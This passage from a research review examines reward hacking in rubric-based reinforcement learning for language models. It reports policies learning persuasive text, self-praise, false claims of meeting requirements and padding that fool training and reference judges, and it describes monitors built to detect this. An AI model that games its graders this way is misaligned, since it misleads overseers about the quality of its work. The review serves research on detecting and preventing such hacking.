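| After fine-tuning | 87.8 | 89.7 |

Rubrics made the judge more accurate, especially before fine-tuning, as they did for Gunjal and colleagues. But policies trained with this judge still earned high rewards from it and low scores from the reference judge, and Liu, Yu and colleagues describe the hacking as similar to what they saw without rubrics. This happened although the rubrics came from the reference judge, which should have helped. The experiment is the closest available test of whether rubrics add resistance to reward hacking, and its result is negative.

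However, it doesn't test the usual rubric reward, because the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark, as in implicit aggregation. The judge could therefore disregard any criterion without the mark showing it. If the judge had been required to give a verdict on each criterion, with a formula to add them up, it might have resisted reward hacking for longer or failed sooner. None of these studies compares a rubric sum with a holistic score under equal optimisation while tracking both the proxy reward and an independent reference score for each. Such a study may not have been published yet. Mahmoud and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that a systematic account of reward hacking was lacking even for rubric rewards alone.

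#### When the reference judge is fooled as well

The reasoning judges at first seemed to be a solution. Policies trained on them earned nearly the maximum score from the training judge, and their scores from the reference judge also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced these results even though it agreed with the reference judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did (85.9 against 87.8).

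Liu, Yu and colleagues then read the answers of the most successful policy, which started from Llama-3.1-8B. In more than 100 examples, it had learned to consistently write text that persuades a judge to give a high mark without doing what the user asked. Changing the reference judge's instructions, including adding rules against this behaviour, didn't stop it. The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard. On that benchmark, the policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

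The reasoning judges succeeded only if they had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without that step produced policies that the reference judge scored poorly, as the non-reasoning judges had. One plausible explanation is that imitation passed on the reference judge's flaws, so outputs that earned undeserved high scores from the training judge earned them from the reference judge too. In that case, the policy trained on the "better" judge was hacking both judges, and this went unnoticed because both judges' scores were rising.

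*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which checks rubric-trained policies with a second judge every 20 steps, argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove a divergence between the two judges' score curves, because it shifts a curve by a constant. That is correct for a fixed bias, but the reference judge's error in the Llama experiment grew as the policy found more persuasive text. In a comparison of rubrics with holistic scores, a reward could therefore appear to resist hacking only because its judge shares weaknesses with the reference judge. Using reference judges from several model families would reduce this risk, but GPT-4.1 misjudged the answers even though it was from a different family from the training judge, so people also need to read the answers.

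## How do models exploit the judge that applies the rubric?

Liu, Yu and colleagues saw reward hacking when a judge read a rubric and then gave one overall score. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, studied the more common rubric reward, a weighted sum of separate verdicts. They asked how much of the reward gained in training comes from the judge's mistakes. They did not compare this reward with a single overall score, so their results show how a rubric reward fails but not whether a single score would have failed sooner.

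They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each domain they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the policy's answers using the same rubrics and grading instructions. A criterion counts towards the panel's score, the reference reward, only if all three models mark it as met.

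### Why 83% agreement is not enough

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy. The table gives some of the medical results. "False credits" are criteria the judge accepts but the panel rejects, and "false refusals" are the reverse. Both are percentages of all verdicts. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the estimated share of the judge's credits that are false if 30% of the criteria are truly met.

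| Judge | Agreement (%) | False credits (%) | False refusals (%) | Share of credits that are false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 31 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 | 56 |

GPT-4o-mini agrees with the panel on 83% of verdicts, but almost a third of the points it awards are undeserved. If an answer meets 30 of 100 criteria, GPT-4o-mini credits 23.2 of those and wrongly refuses the other 6.8. It also credits 10.3 of the 70 that the answer doesn't meet, so 10.3 of its 33.5 credits, or 31%, are undeserved. The 30% assumption is realistic, since the panel gave the untrained policy 29% of the available points on a sample of medical prompts.

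Many of the credits GPT-4o-mini gives are false because most criteria are unmet, just as many positive results on a screening test for a rare disease are false because most people tested don't have it. GPT-4o-mini is more likely to make a mistake on a criterion that the answer meets (6.8 out of 30, or 23%) than on one it doesn't (10.3 out of 70, or 15%). But there are more than twice as many unmet criteria, so even a modest error rate on them produces many false credits. In science, where it agrees with the panel on 75.8% of verdicts and false credits make up 19.8% of all verdicts, 44% of the credits it gives are false by the same calculation.

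These figures describe only the start of training, when the policy has not yet adapted to the judge.

### The exploitation rate

To follow what happens next, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the policy has just started to get credit for. They graded answers to 300 test prompts per domain every 25 training steps. For each criterion $k$, let $N_k = 1$ if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_k = 1$ if all three panel members reject it now. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight,

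$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Suppose the judge newly credits criteria worth 10, 8, 5 and 2 points. If all three panel members reject the 10-point criterion, the rate is 10/25, or 40%. If two of them also reject the 8-point criterion, the rate stays at 40%, because one vote in favour is enough to keep a criterion out of the numerator.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
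|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of newly awarded credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answers. The proxy reward kept rising, while the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy improved by the panel's standards and kept most of that improvement, but the later gains in proxy reward largely did not reflect better answers. With the strong judge, the proxy and reference rewards rose together.

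A rising exploitation rate doesn't prove on its own that the policy is getting better at fooling the judge. Once a policy has learned most of what it can, few of its new credits reflect real improvement, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of them. The gap between the two rewards is better evidence. Let $T$ be the share of criteria truly met, $a$ the chance that the judge credits an unmet criterion and $b$ the chance that it refuses a met one. The share it credits is then

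$$P = a + (1 - a - b)\,T.$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, uses this formula for errors that depend only on whether an answer is correct. For GPT-4o-mini in medicine, $a$ is about 0.15 and $b$ about 0.23, so $1 - a - b$ is about 0.63. If those rates had stayed constant, every ten points of true improvement would have raised the judge's score by about six. But the judge's score rose by much more than the panel's, so the judge's error rates must have changed as the policy changed. The exploitation rate suggests that false credits were the main reason.

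Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of grading error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment they review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72% on a maths benchmark after researchers randomly reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. It reached 76% with correct rewards. The random reversals gave the policy nothing to exploit. In another experiment, by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

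GPT-4o-mini's mistakes seem to follow patterns that a policy can learn, although Mahmoud and colleagues found no trick as crude as a single word that earns credit by itself. Writing more is one way to trigger these mistakes. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. A longer answer covers more topics, which gives a lenient judge more chances to find something that resembles what a criterion requires.

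### HealthBench and larger policies

The medical policies were also tested on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 was not used in training or on the panel.

| Training step | HealthBench, weak judge (%) | HealthBench, strong judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 150 | 27.5 | 28.5 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak judge, the score peaks at step 200 and then falls, as is usual in over-optimisation. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but their scores show a loss of 19%. Under the strong judge, the score levels off at about step 350. Stopping at step 200 under the weak judge would still have achieved three quarters of the best gain under the strong judge. GPT-4o-mini's own reward did not indicate when to stop, because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

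Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. GPT-4o-mini gave all three policies similar rewards, so its rewards largely failed to reflect the larger policies' higher quality.

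### Three kinds of false credit

The four main runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence explaining the training judge's mistake without mentioning the topic. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into three types.

One of their sample criteria requires an answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The answers in the table are invented to show how a judge could wrongly credit each one.

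| Type of failure | Share of cases (%) | Answer that gets false credit |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0 | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." The answer never mentions dilution. |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6 | "Mild anaemia in pregnancy is usually normal and doesn't mean you are losing red cells." The judge fills in the explanation itself. |
| Loose matching | 29.4 | "The body makes more blood in pregnancy to supply the placenta." The topic is right but the claim is missing. |

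Nearly all of the partly met criteria, 32.9% of all cases, involved an answer that satisfied one required element and lacked another. The grading instructions already told the judge to refuse credit unless every part was met, so a clearer instruction is unlikely to stop it from crediting partial answers. Splitting the criteria into single requirements might work. RubricHub's generators were supposed to write criteria that each tested one thing, but the pregnancy criterion shows that they didn't always do so.

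The boundaries between the types are blurry. The second type includes answers that make the main claim but leave out a required reason or qualifier, and these are 16.6% of the total. It seems just as natural to count them as partly met compound criteria, and that type would then cover more than half of all false credits.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was almost the same for both judges and barely changed between domains or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the failures reflect basic limits of checking rubrics with language models, rather than the weaknesses of one model. This is plausible, but the two judges applied the same rubrics and GPT-5.4 described every failure, which would make the mixes look alike in any case. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and it had to begin each description by stating that the training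 judge had failed, so it could not report that the panel had been too strict.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) offers some support from a different setting, in which judges grade work by research and coding agents. It finds substantial noise in detailed verdicts, even from frontier models. Checking several criteria in one call used less computation but reduced accuracy, and majority voting helped with diminishing returns. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges graded the whole rubric in one call, which may have caused some of the errors. Single-call grading was probably not the main problem, because grading each medical criterion separately changed the judges' agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points.

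### A model that grades itself

Frontier developers may have no stronger model to use as a judge, so Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model grade itself in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote plans for research goals taken from published papers. A frozen copy of the same model judged the plans against ten criteria that another language model had extracted from each paper. The judge could see the rubric but the policy couldn't, which made grading a plan easier than writing one.

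Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same model family, is at the bottom of Mahmoud and colleagues' table. It gives false credit so often that more than half of its credits would be undeserved. Goel and colleagues had also noticed that models of this size were too lenient. They made the judge list a plan's weaknesses before grading it, and count a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. They also capped plans at 750 words, because early plans had grown much longer.

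These precautions delayed the problem without removing it. The self-graded score kept rising throughout training, but from about step 120 it began to diverge from the score given by Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger judge not used in training. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have inflated the self-graded score. The plans also became more efficient in cost and effort by the policy's own grading, but less efficient by Claude's.

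Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100 for their main results, and 25 machine-learning experts compared its plans with those of the original model. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and gave them an average of 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3. So self-graded rubric rewards produced real gains, at least when training stopped early enough. But the trained model won only 36% of the comparisons on feasibility, which covered unnecessary steps and complexity. This result matches Claude's assessment of efficiency and suggests that the policy was already exploiting a weakness in its own grading before the overall scores diverged.

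A KL penalty did not help either. When Goel and colleagues trained a smaller policy, Claude scored it 23.3 with the penalty and 29.7 without it. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small KL penalty in all their runs, and the exploitation rate under the weak judge still rose.

### How far to trust the panel

A "false credit" in these studies means that stronger models disagree with the training judge, but the stronger models could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with medical and science experts, who graded answers to 100 prompts in each field. The measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails.

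| Judge | Medicine (macro-F1) | Science (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel, rejecting only when unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agrees with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other in other studies. GPT-4o-mini agrees with the experts less, but the gap is smaller than its disagreement with the panel might suggest. GPT-OSS-120B agrees with the experts as well as the panel members do. The panel rejects 15–21% of GPT-OSS-120B's new credits in medicine, but it's unclear how many of those rejected credits are really false, so the finding that a strong judge still gets exploited is weaker than it looks.

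Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates conservative because they count a credit as false only if the whole panel rejects it. The rates would not be conservative if all three models were stricter than people. Goel and colleagues found that frontier judges were much stricter than their experts. The judges agreed 89–98% of the time when the experts said a plan failed a criterion, but only 22–49% of the time when the experts said it met one. Part of this gap came from the task, since the experts tended to accept a criterion that a plan had addressed imperfectly. Still, many disputes about unstated content also concern criteria that are imperfectly addressed, and a human reader might side with the lenient judge. Claude 4 Sonnet, which Goel and colleagues used to decide when to stop training, agreed with the experts' overall preferences only half the time.

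The trend under the weak judge is better supported than the exact rates, because the HealthBench scores also fell and the rise appeared with all three policy sizes. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and their error bars cover only the choice of test prompts. The late HealthBench decline of 1.5 points could therefore be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

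They also compared only two judges in training, which is too few to show that agreement with the panel determines how well a policy performs. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested 12 judges on HealthBench and on PRBench's legal and financial tasks, and found only a loose relationship between agreement and policy performance. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.46 on HealthBench after training with Grok 4.20 but only 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed more closely with the frontier models. Gemma 4 26B captured 95% of the available improvement on average, at about 1% of the estimated cost of grading with a frontier model.

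Very inaccurate judges caused harm in some runs, but a moderately accurate one could too. On the hard HealthBench prompts, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B had almost the same F1 agreement with the frontier models, about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best 8-billion-parameter policies, while the policy that used Qwen3-8B, and so graded itself, ended up worse than it started. This is consistent with Gupta and Joshi's argument that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement only on fixed answers and did not track how each judge's errors changed during training, so their results don't show what made the difference.

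## Which judge biases does training find, and how can hacking be detected?

Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting and when the exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known bias to the reward in a test environment called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

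CHERRL uses two judges. One grades the answer against the rubric and returns a clean score between 0 and 1. The other ignores quality and checks for a single feature, such as self-praise. The policy trains on the sum

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one answer has a clean score of 0.8, and another has a clean score of 0.5 but ends by praising itself. Their proxy rewards are 0.8 and 1.0, so training favours the worse answer. Because the researchers record the clean score separately, they can see how much of any rise in the proxy reward comes from the bonus.

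They planted four biases:

- **Lexical:** the answer uses particular words, such as "empower", or a closing phrase like "feel free".
- **Format:** the answer has a rigid three-part structure.
- **Tone:** the answer offers blessings or reassuring pleasantries.
- **Self-praise:** the answer commends itself, for instance by stating that it meets every requirement.

The last bias resembles the claims of compliance that a policy learned to make when Liu and Wang trained it on Rubric-ARM. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, in eight runs with one bias each. They used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges.

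The score is "clean" only in the sense that it includes no bonus, because the first judge has biases of its own. Two of the researchers regraded answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

### When hacking starts

Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which two conditions hold together:

1. The average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score reaches a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. Only the bonus separates the two, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earned it.
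2. Among answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, the share that contain the feature reaches 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. A text-matching rule, not the judge, decides whether an answer contains it.

They smooth both measures over five steps. Each of the 12 threshold combinations gives a candidate onset, and the most common candidate becomes the official onset.

The onset marks the point at which the policy adopts the feature, which may come before quality suffers, because neither condition requires the clean score to stop rising. The second condition is easier to meet than it looks, because an answer with the feature can enter the top group with a clean score of only 0.49, compared with 0.99 for an answer without it.

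The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight runs, where the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were tone in instruction following and format in health. The table shows the six hacked runs, with IFBench as the benchmark for instruction following and HealthBench for health.

| Task | Bias | Onset (step) | Range of candidates | Benchmark score |
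|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 |
| | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 |
| Health | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 |
| | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 |

Training without a planted bias raised IFBench from 31.7 to 33.3 and HealthBench from 42.8 to 47.4. Every hacked policy scored lower. In the health task, the lexical and tone biases erased most of the gain, while self-praise left the policy 6.7 points below its starting score. In both tasks, self-praise appeared last and did the most damage, so a run that looks fine after 400 steps may still go badly wrong.

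A benchmark based on a model's preferences could miss this hacking. On Arena-Hard, the instruction-following policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hacked answers happened to suit the model that judges Arena-Hard.

### Why training finds some biases sooner

Wang and colleagues call the ease with which a policy finds a bias its discoverability, and measure it by the onset. They argue that a policy finds a bias sooner if the feature already tends to occur in good answers, because training then reinforces the two together. To test this, they calculate an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An answer counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. The numbers below are invented:

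| | With self-praise | Without | Odds of self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 good answers | 4 | 36 | 4/36 = 0.11 |
| 60 poor answers | 10 | 50 | 10/50 = 0.20 |

The odds ratio is 0.11/0.20, or about 0.56. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more typical of poor answers than of good ones.

In the real runs, self-praise had odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 and took more than 450 steps to appear. Format had a ratio of 0.86 and appeared at step 301. The three biases that appeared within 120 steps had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. Within each task, the three onsets follow the predicted order, which would happen by chance once in 36 times. This is suggestive, but there were only six runs, and the two latest onsets were both self-praise.

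The relationship also looks fragile. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and report that it held for every bonus size. Their figures don't bear this out:

| Bonus | Format, instruction following | Lexical, health |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | ratio 0.88, onset 316 | ratio 0.79, onset 133 |
| 0.5 | ratio 0.86, onset 301 | ratio 0.91, onset 91 |
| 1.0 | ratio 0.95, onset 262 | ratio 0.87, onset 70 |

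The bias with the higher ratio should appear first, but this happens only at a bonus of 0.5. When the ratios are calculated from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, the format bias has the higher ratio at all three bonus sizes but still appears much later than the other bias. The mismatch might be because the two runs involve different tasks, but the main claim also pools both tasks.

The proposed mechanism is also probably too weak. In the invented example, suppose that good answers have a clean score of 0.8 and poor ones 0.3. Answers with self-praise then average 0.44, which is 0.07 below the others' average of 0.51, but they earn a bonus of 0.5. Because the bonus is so much larger than the loss, the policy should easily learn self-praise once it has tried it a few times.

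A simpler explanation is that the policy hardly ever praised itself at first. The odds ratio doesn't measure how often self-praise occurs, so it would be about the same if self-praise were ten times rarer. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why two of their runs avoided hacking.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of frequency directly, though their judges checked maths answers and did not use rubrics. Before training, they multiplied how often the policy produced each faulty pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it started with the one that had the highest product. The pattern with the highest judge error rate was exploited first in only six. In a later pair of runs, the policy first exploited a pattern that made up about 2% of answers and fooled the judge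 61% of the time, rather than one that made up about 0.5% and fooled it 90% of the time.

CHERRL's second judge is designed to reward the feature whenever it appears, so by this reasoning the starting frequency should largely determine how soon the policy finds each bias. The evidence is limited because Lyu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and had to fine-tune it to produce the patterns. Their product also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily later took over, and blocking the first pattern with a rule delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps.

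Chance also affects when hacking begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the onset of hacking in coding tasks varied substantially between repeated runs, and that the initial hacking rate alone did not determine it. Wang and colleagues report one onset for each combination of task, bias and bonus size. Chance could easily explain the gap between steps 68 and 91, but probably not the gap between steps 68 and 478.

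### How fast a policy exploits a bias

Once hacking had started, the feature usually spread quickly. In the health run with the lexical bias, its prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The one exception was the format bias in instruction following, which took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference to how fast the feature spread.

Wang and colleagues call this second property exploitability and think it depends on how hard the pattern is to produce. They explicitly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, 300 times per bias. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for the lexical bias, 99% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format.

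This explanation rests on a single slow run, since the model never adopted the format in health. It also seems incomplete, because a model that can produce the format two times in three on request should have been able to get well past 30%. Perhaps a three-part structure doesn't suit many of the instructions, and using it would have lowered the clean score.

### Reading the training log

A developer with an ordinary judge has no clean score to compare with the proxy reward. *Rubric Dropout* substitutes regular checks by a second, stronger judge. Wang and colleagues instead built an agent that looks for hacking in the training log. It can see each step's prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy rewards, but not the clean scores or the bonus.

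The agent compares answers from early and late in training, guesses what has changed, and writes short programs to measure how common the suspicious feature is at different steps. It then narrows down the range of steps in which the feature rapidly became more common, and reports a step with its evidence.

The table compares the agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, so the difference should mostly reflect the specialised tools and procedure.

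| Run | Official onset | Log-reading agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, lexical | 116 | 132 | 220 |
| Instruction following, format | 301 | 383 | 341 |
| Instruction following, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 |
| Health, tone | 68 | 75 | 91 |
| Health, lexical | 91 | 86 | 96 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 |
| Total error (steps) | | 120 | 198 |

The log-reading agent's estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the format run, where its estimate still fell within the range of candidate onsets. A simpler monitor, which read a few answers and their reasoning at each of 16 steps without comparing the steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Giving it the proxy rewards did not help. A friendly closing line, for example, looks harmless in one answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears across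 many answers.

The agent costs only about five cents per run, but it needs a complete log, and Wang and colleagues tested it only after training had finished. Knowing how the answers end up makes it much easier to find where the change began, so these results don't show that the agent could detect hacking during a run. They also scored it only on the six hacked runs. They could have used the two runs without hacking to test for false alarms, and without such a test we can't tell how much to trust an alert.

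The agent can misidentify the cause of hacking even when it gets the timing about right. In the health run with the tone bias, its estimate of the onset was seven steps off, but it attributed the hacking to padding with commentary about the answer. A version using Qwen3.5-397B-A17B came within one step of the onset in the health run with the self-praise bias, but attributed the hacking to a format template. A developer relying on that diagnosis would have fixed the wrong part of the reward.

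All the planted biases leave visible traces, such as a repeated phrase or a fixed layout. False claims that differ from answer to answer would be much harder to count. Wang and colleagues accept that subtler hacks may require a stronger external evaluation or human help.

### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a judge or anyone to read the answers. It relies on a policy writing much better answers when it can see the rubric. On their medical prompts, the untrained policy scored 0.25 with the reference panel when it saw only the question, and 0.75 when its instructions included the rubric. Training should teach the policy to write answers like those it writes with the rubric, but without seeing it.

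The self-internalisation gap measures how far it has got. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable those same answers are under the policy with the rubric and without it. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\,(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}).$$

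The gap is the drop in an answer's log-probability when the rubric is removed from the prompt, written as a negative number. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, so the gap is −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7, the gap narrows to −0.2. At zero, the policy would write the same answers with or without the rubric.

The correlation between the gap and the reference reward was 0.91 to 0.97 in the four main runs, which used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Two quantities that both rise for much of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the turning points are a better test. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the gap narrowed for part of training, then levelled off or widened. It was narrowest within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak in every run. GPT-4o-mini's own reward did not indicate when this peak occurred.

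A developer can therefore keep the checkpoint with the narrowest gap. Mahmoud and colleagues tried this on the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The checkpoints chosen this way were at most 0.13% below the best possible checkpoint in reference reward, while those that GPT-4o-mini scored highest were between 0.45% and 1.81% below it. The signal worked, but the benefit was small because the reference reward fell little after its peak. A run that collapsed would be a more demanding test.

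The gap could also narrow because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the runs with the weak judge. The panel's scores for these answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either, because answers lengthened most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped narrowing.

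The method requires a rubric for every test prompt, access to the policy's log-probabilities, and a policy that can already follow a rubric well when given one. Because it produces a single average, it can't show which criteria the policy is exploiting, and it might miss an exploit that affects few prompts.

This method might also miss some habits. If a policy learned to praise itself in every answer, it would probably do so with or without the rubric in its instructions, so self-praise would barely affect the gap in probability between the two cases.

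The gap is also measured against the rubric, so it may not reveal the rubric's own flaws. For example, if a rubric rewards thoroughness but has no criterion for brevity, answers written to satisfy it may be bloated, and the gap will narrow as the policy learns to write bloated answers unprompted.

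## What goes wrong when the judge is accurate but the rubric is incomplete?

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a poor answer, because it checks only what the rubric mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having their panel of three frontier judges compare answers with and without the rubric. The answers came from the untrained policy and from the end of the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

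Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 of the 500 prompts, and they agreed on only 120 of those. On 304 prompts, the trained policy won under the rubric but the untrained policy won when the judges had no rubric. The opposite happened on eight.

The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The last column shows results from the same test on HealthBench prompts.

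| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

For the other runs, the comparison relies on GPT-5.4 alone. In medicine, the overall score fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. So using the strong judge removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths of it in science. But even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

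The reversal is much milder on HealthBench, where the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained policy on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics. Rubric balance can't explain why the scores in the last column fell less, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges giving these scores never saw them. Length is a more likely reason, since answers grew to 1.7 times their original length on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the main test prompts.

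### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics gave too much weight to what an answer should include and too little to what it should avoid. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts into categories. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, and the rest was unclassified. The table gives the share of each category that the policy met before and after training.

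| What the criterion checks | Share of weight (%) | Met before (%) | Met after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists required items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| All presence criteria | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
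| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| All absence criteria | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |

Nearly all of the reward gain came from presence criteria. At these weights, the policy could have failed every absence criterion and still scored about nine points out of 100 higher than when it started. Safety disclaimers improved the most, more than doubling, yet the safety score the panel gave without the rubric fell slightly. One would expect this if the policy had learned to append standard warnings.

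Some of the improvement was real. The largest category of criteria requires specific facts, so the policy had to supply more of the right content to score well on it, and the judges without a rubric also found the answers more complete. But a criterion that rewards a correct fact doesn't penalize a false sentence next to it.

It is easier to write rubric criteria for what an answer should include than for everything it should avoid. If someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, a rubric generator can list the half-dozen points that a good answer should cover, and a reference answer will contain most of them. The possible faults are open-ended. An answer might cite an invented study, exaggerate a rare risk, add irrelevant dietary advice or bury the one important warning under ten headings. The generator can't write a criterion for each of these, and a catch-all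 such as "contains no errors" requires the judge to check every sentence. An extra paragraph may therefore earn the policy credit for another listed point, and it is usually not penalised.

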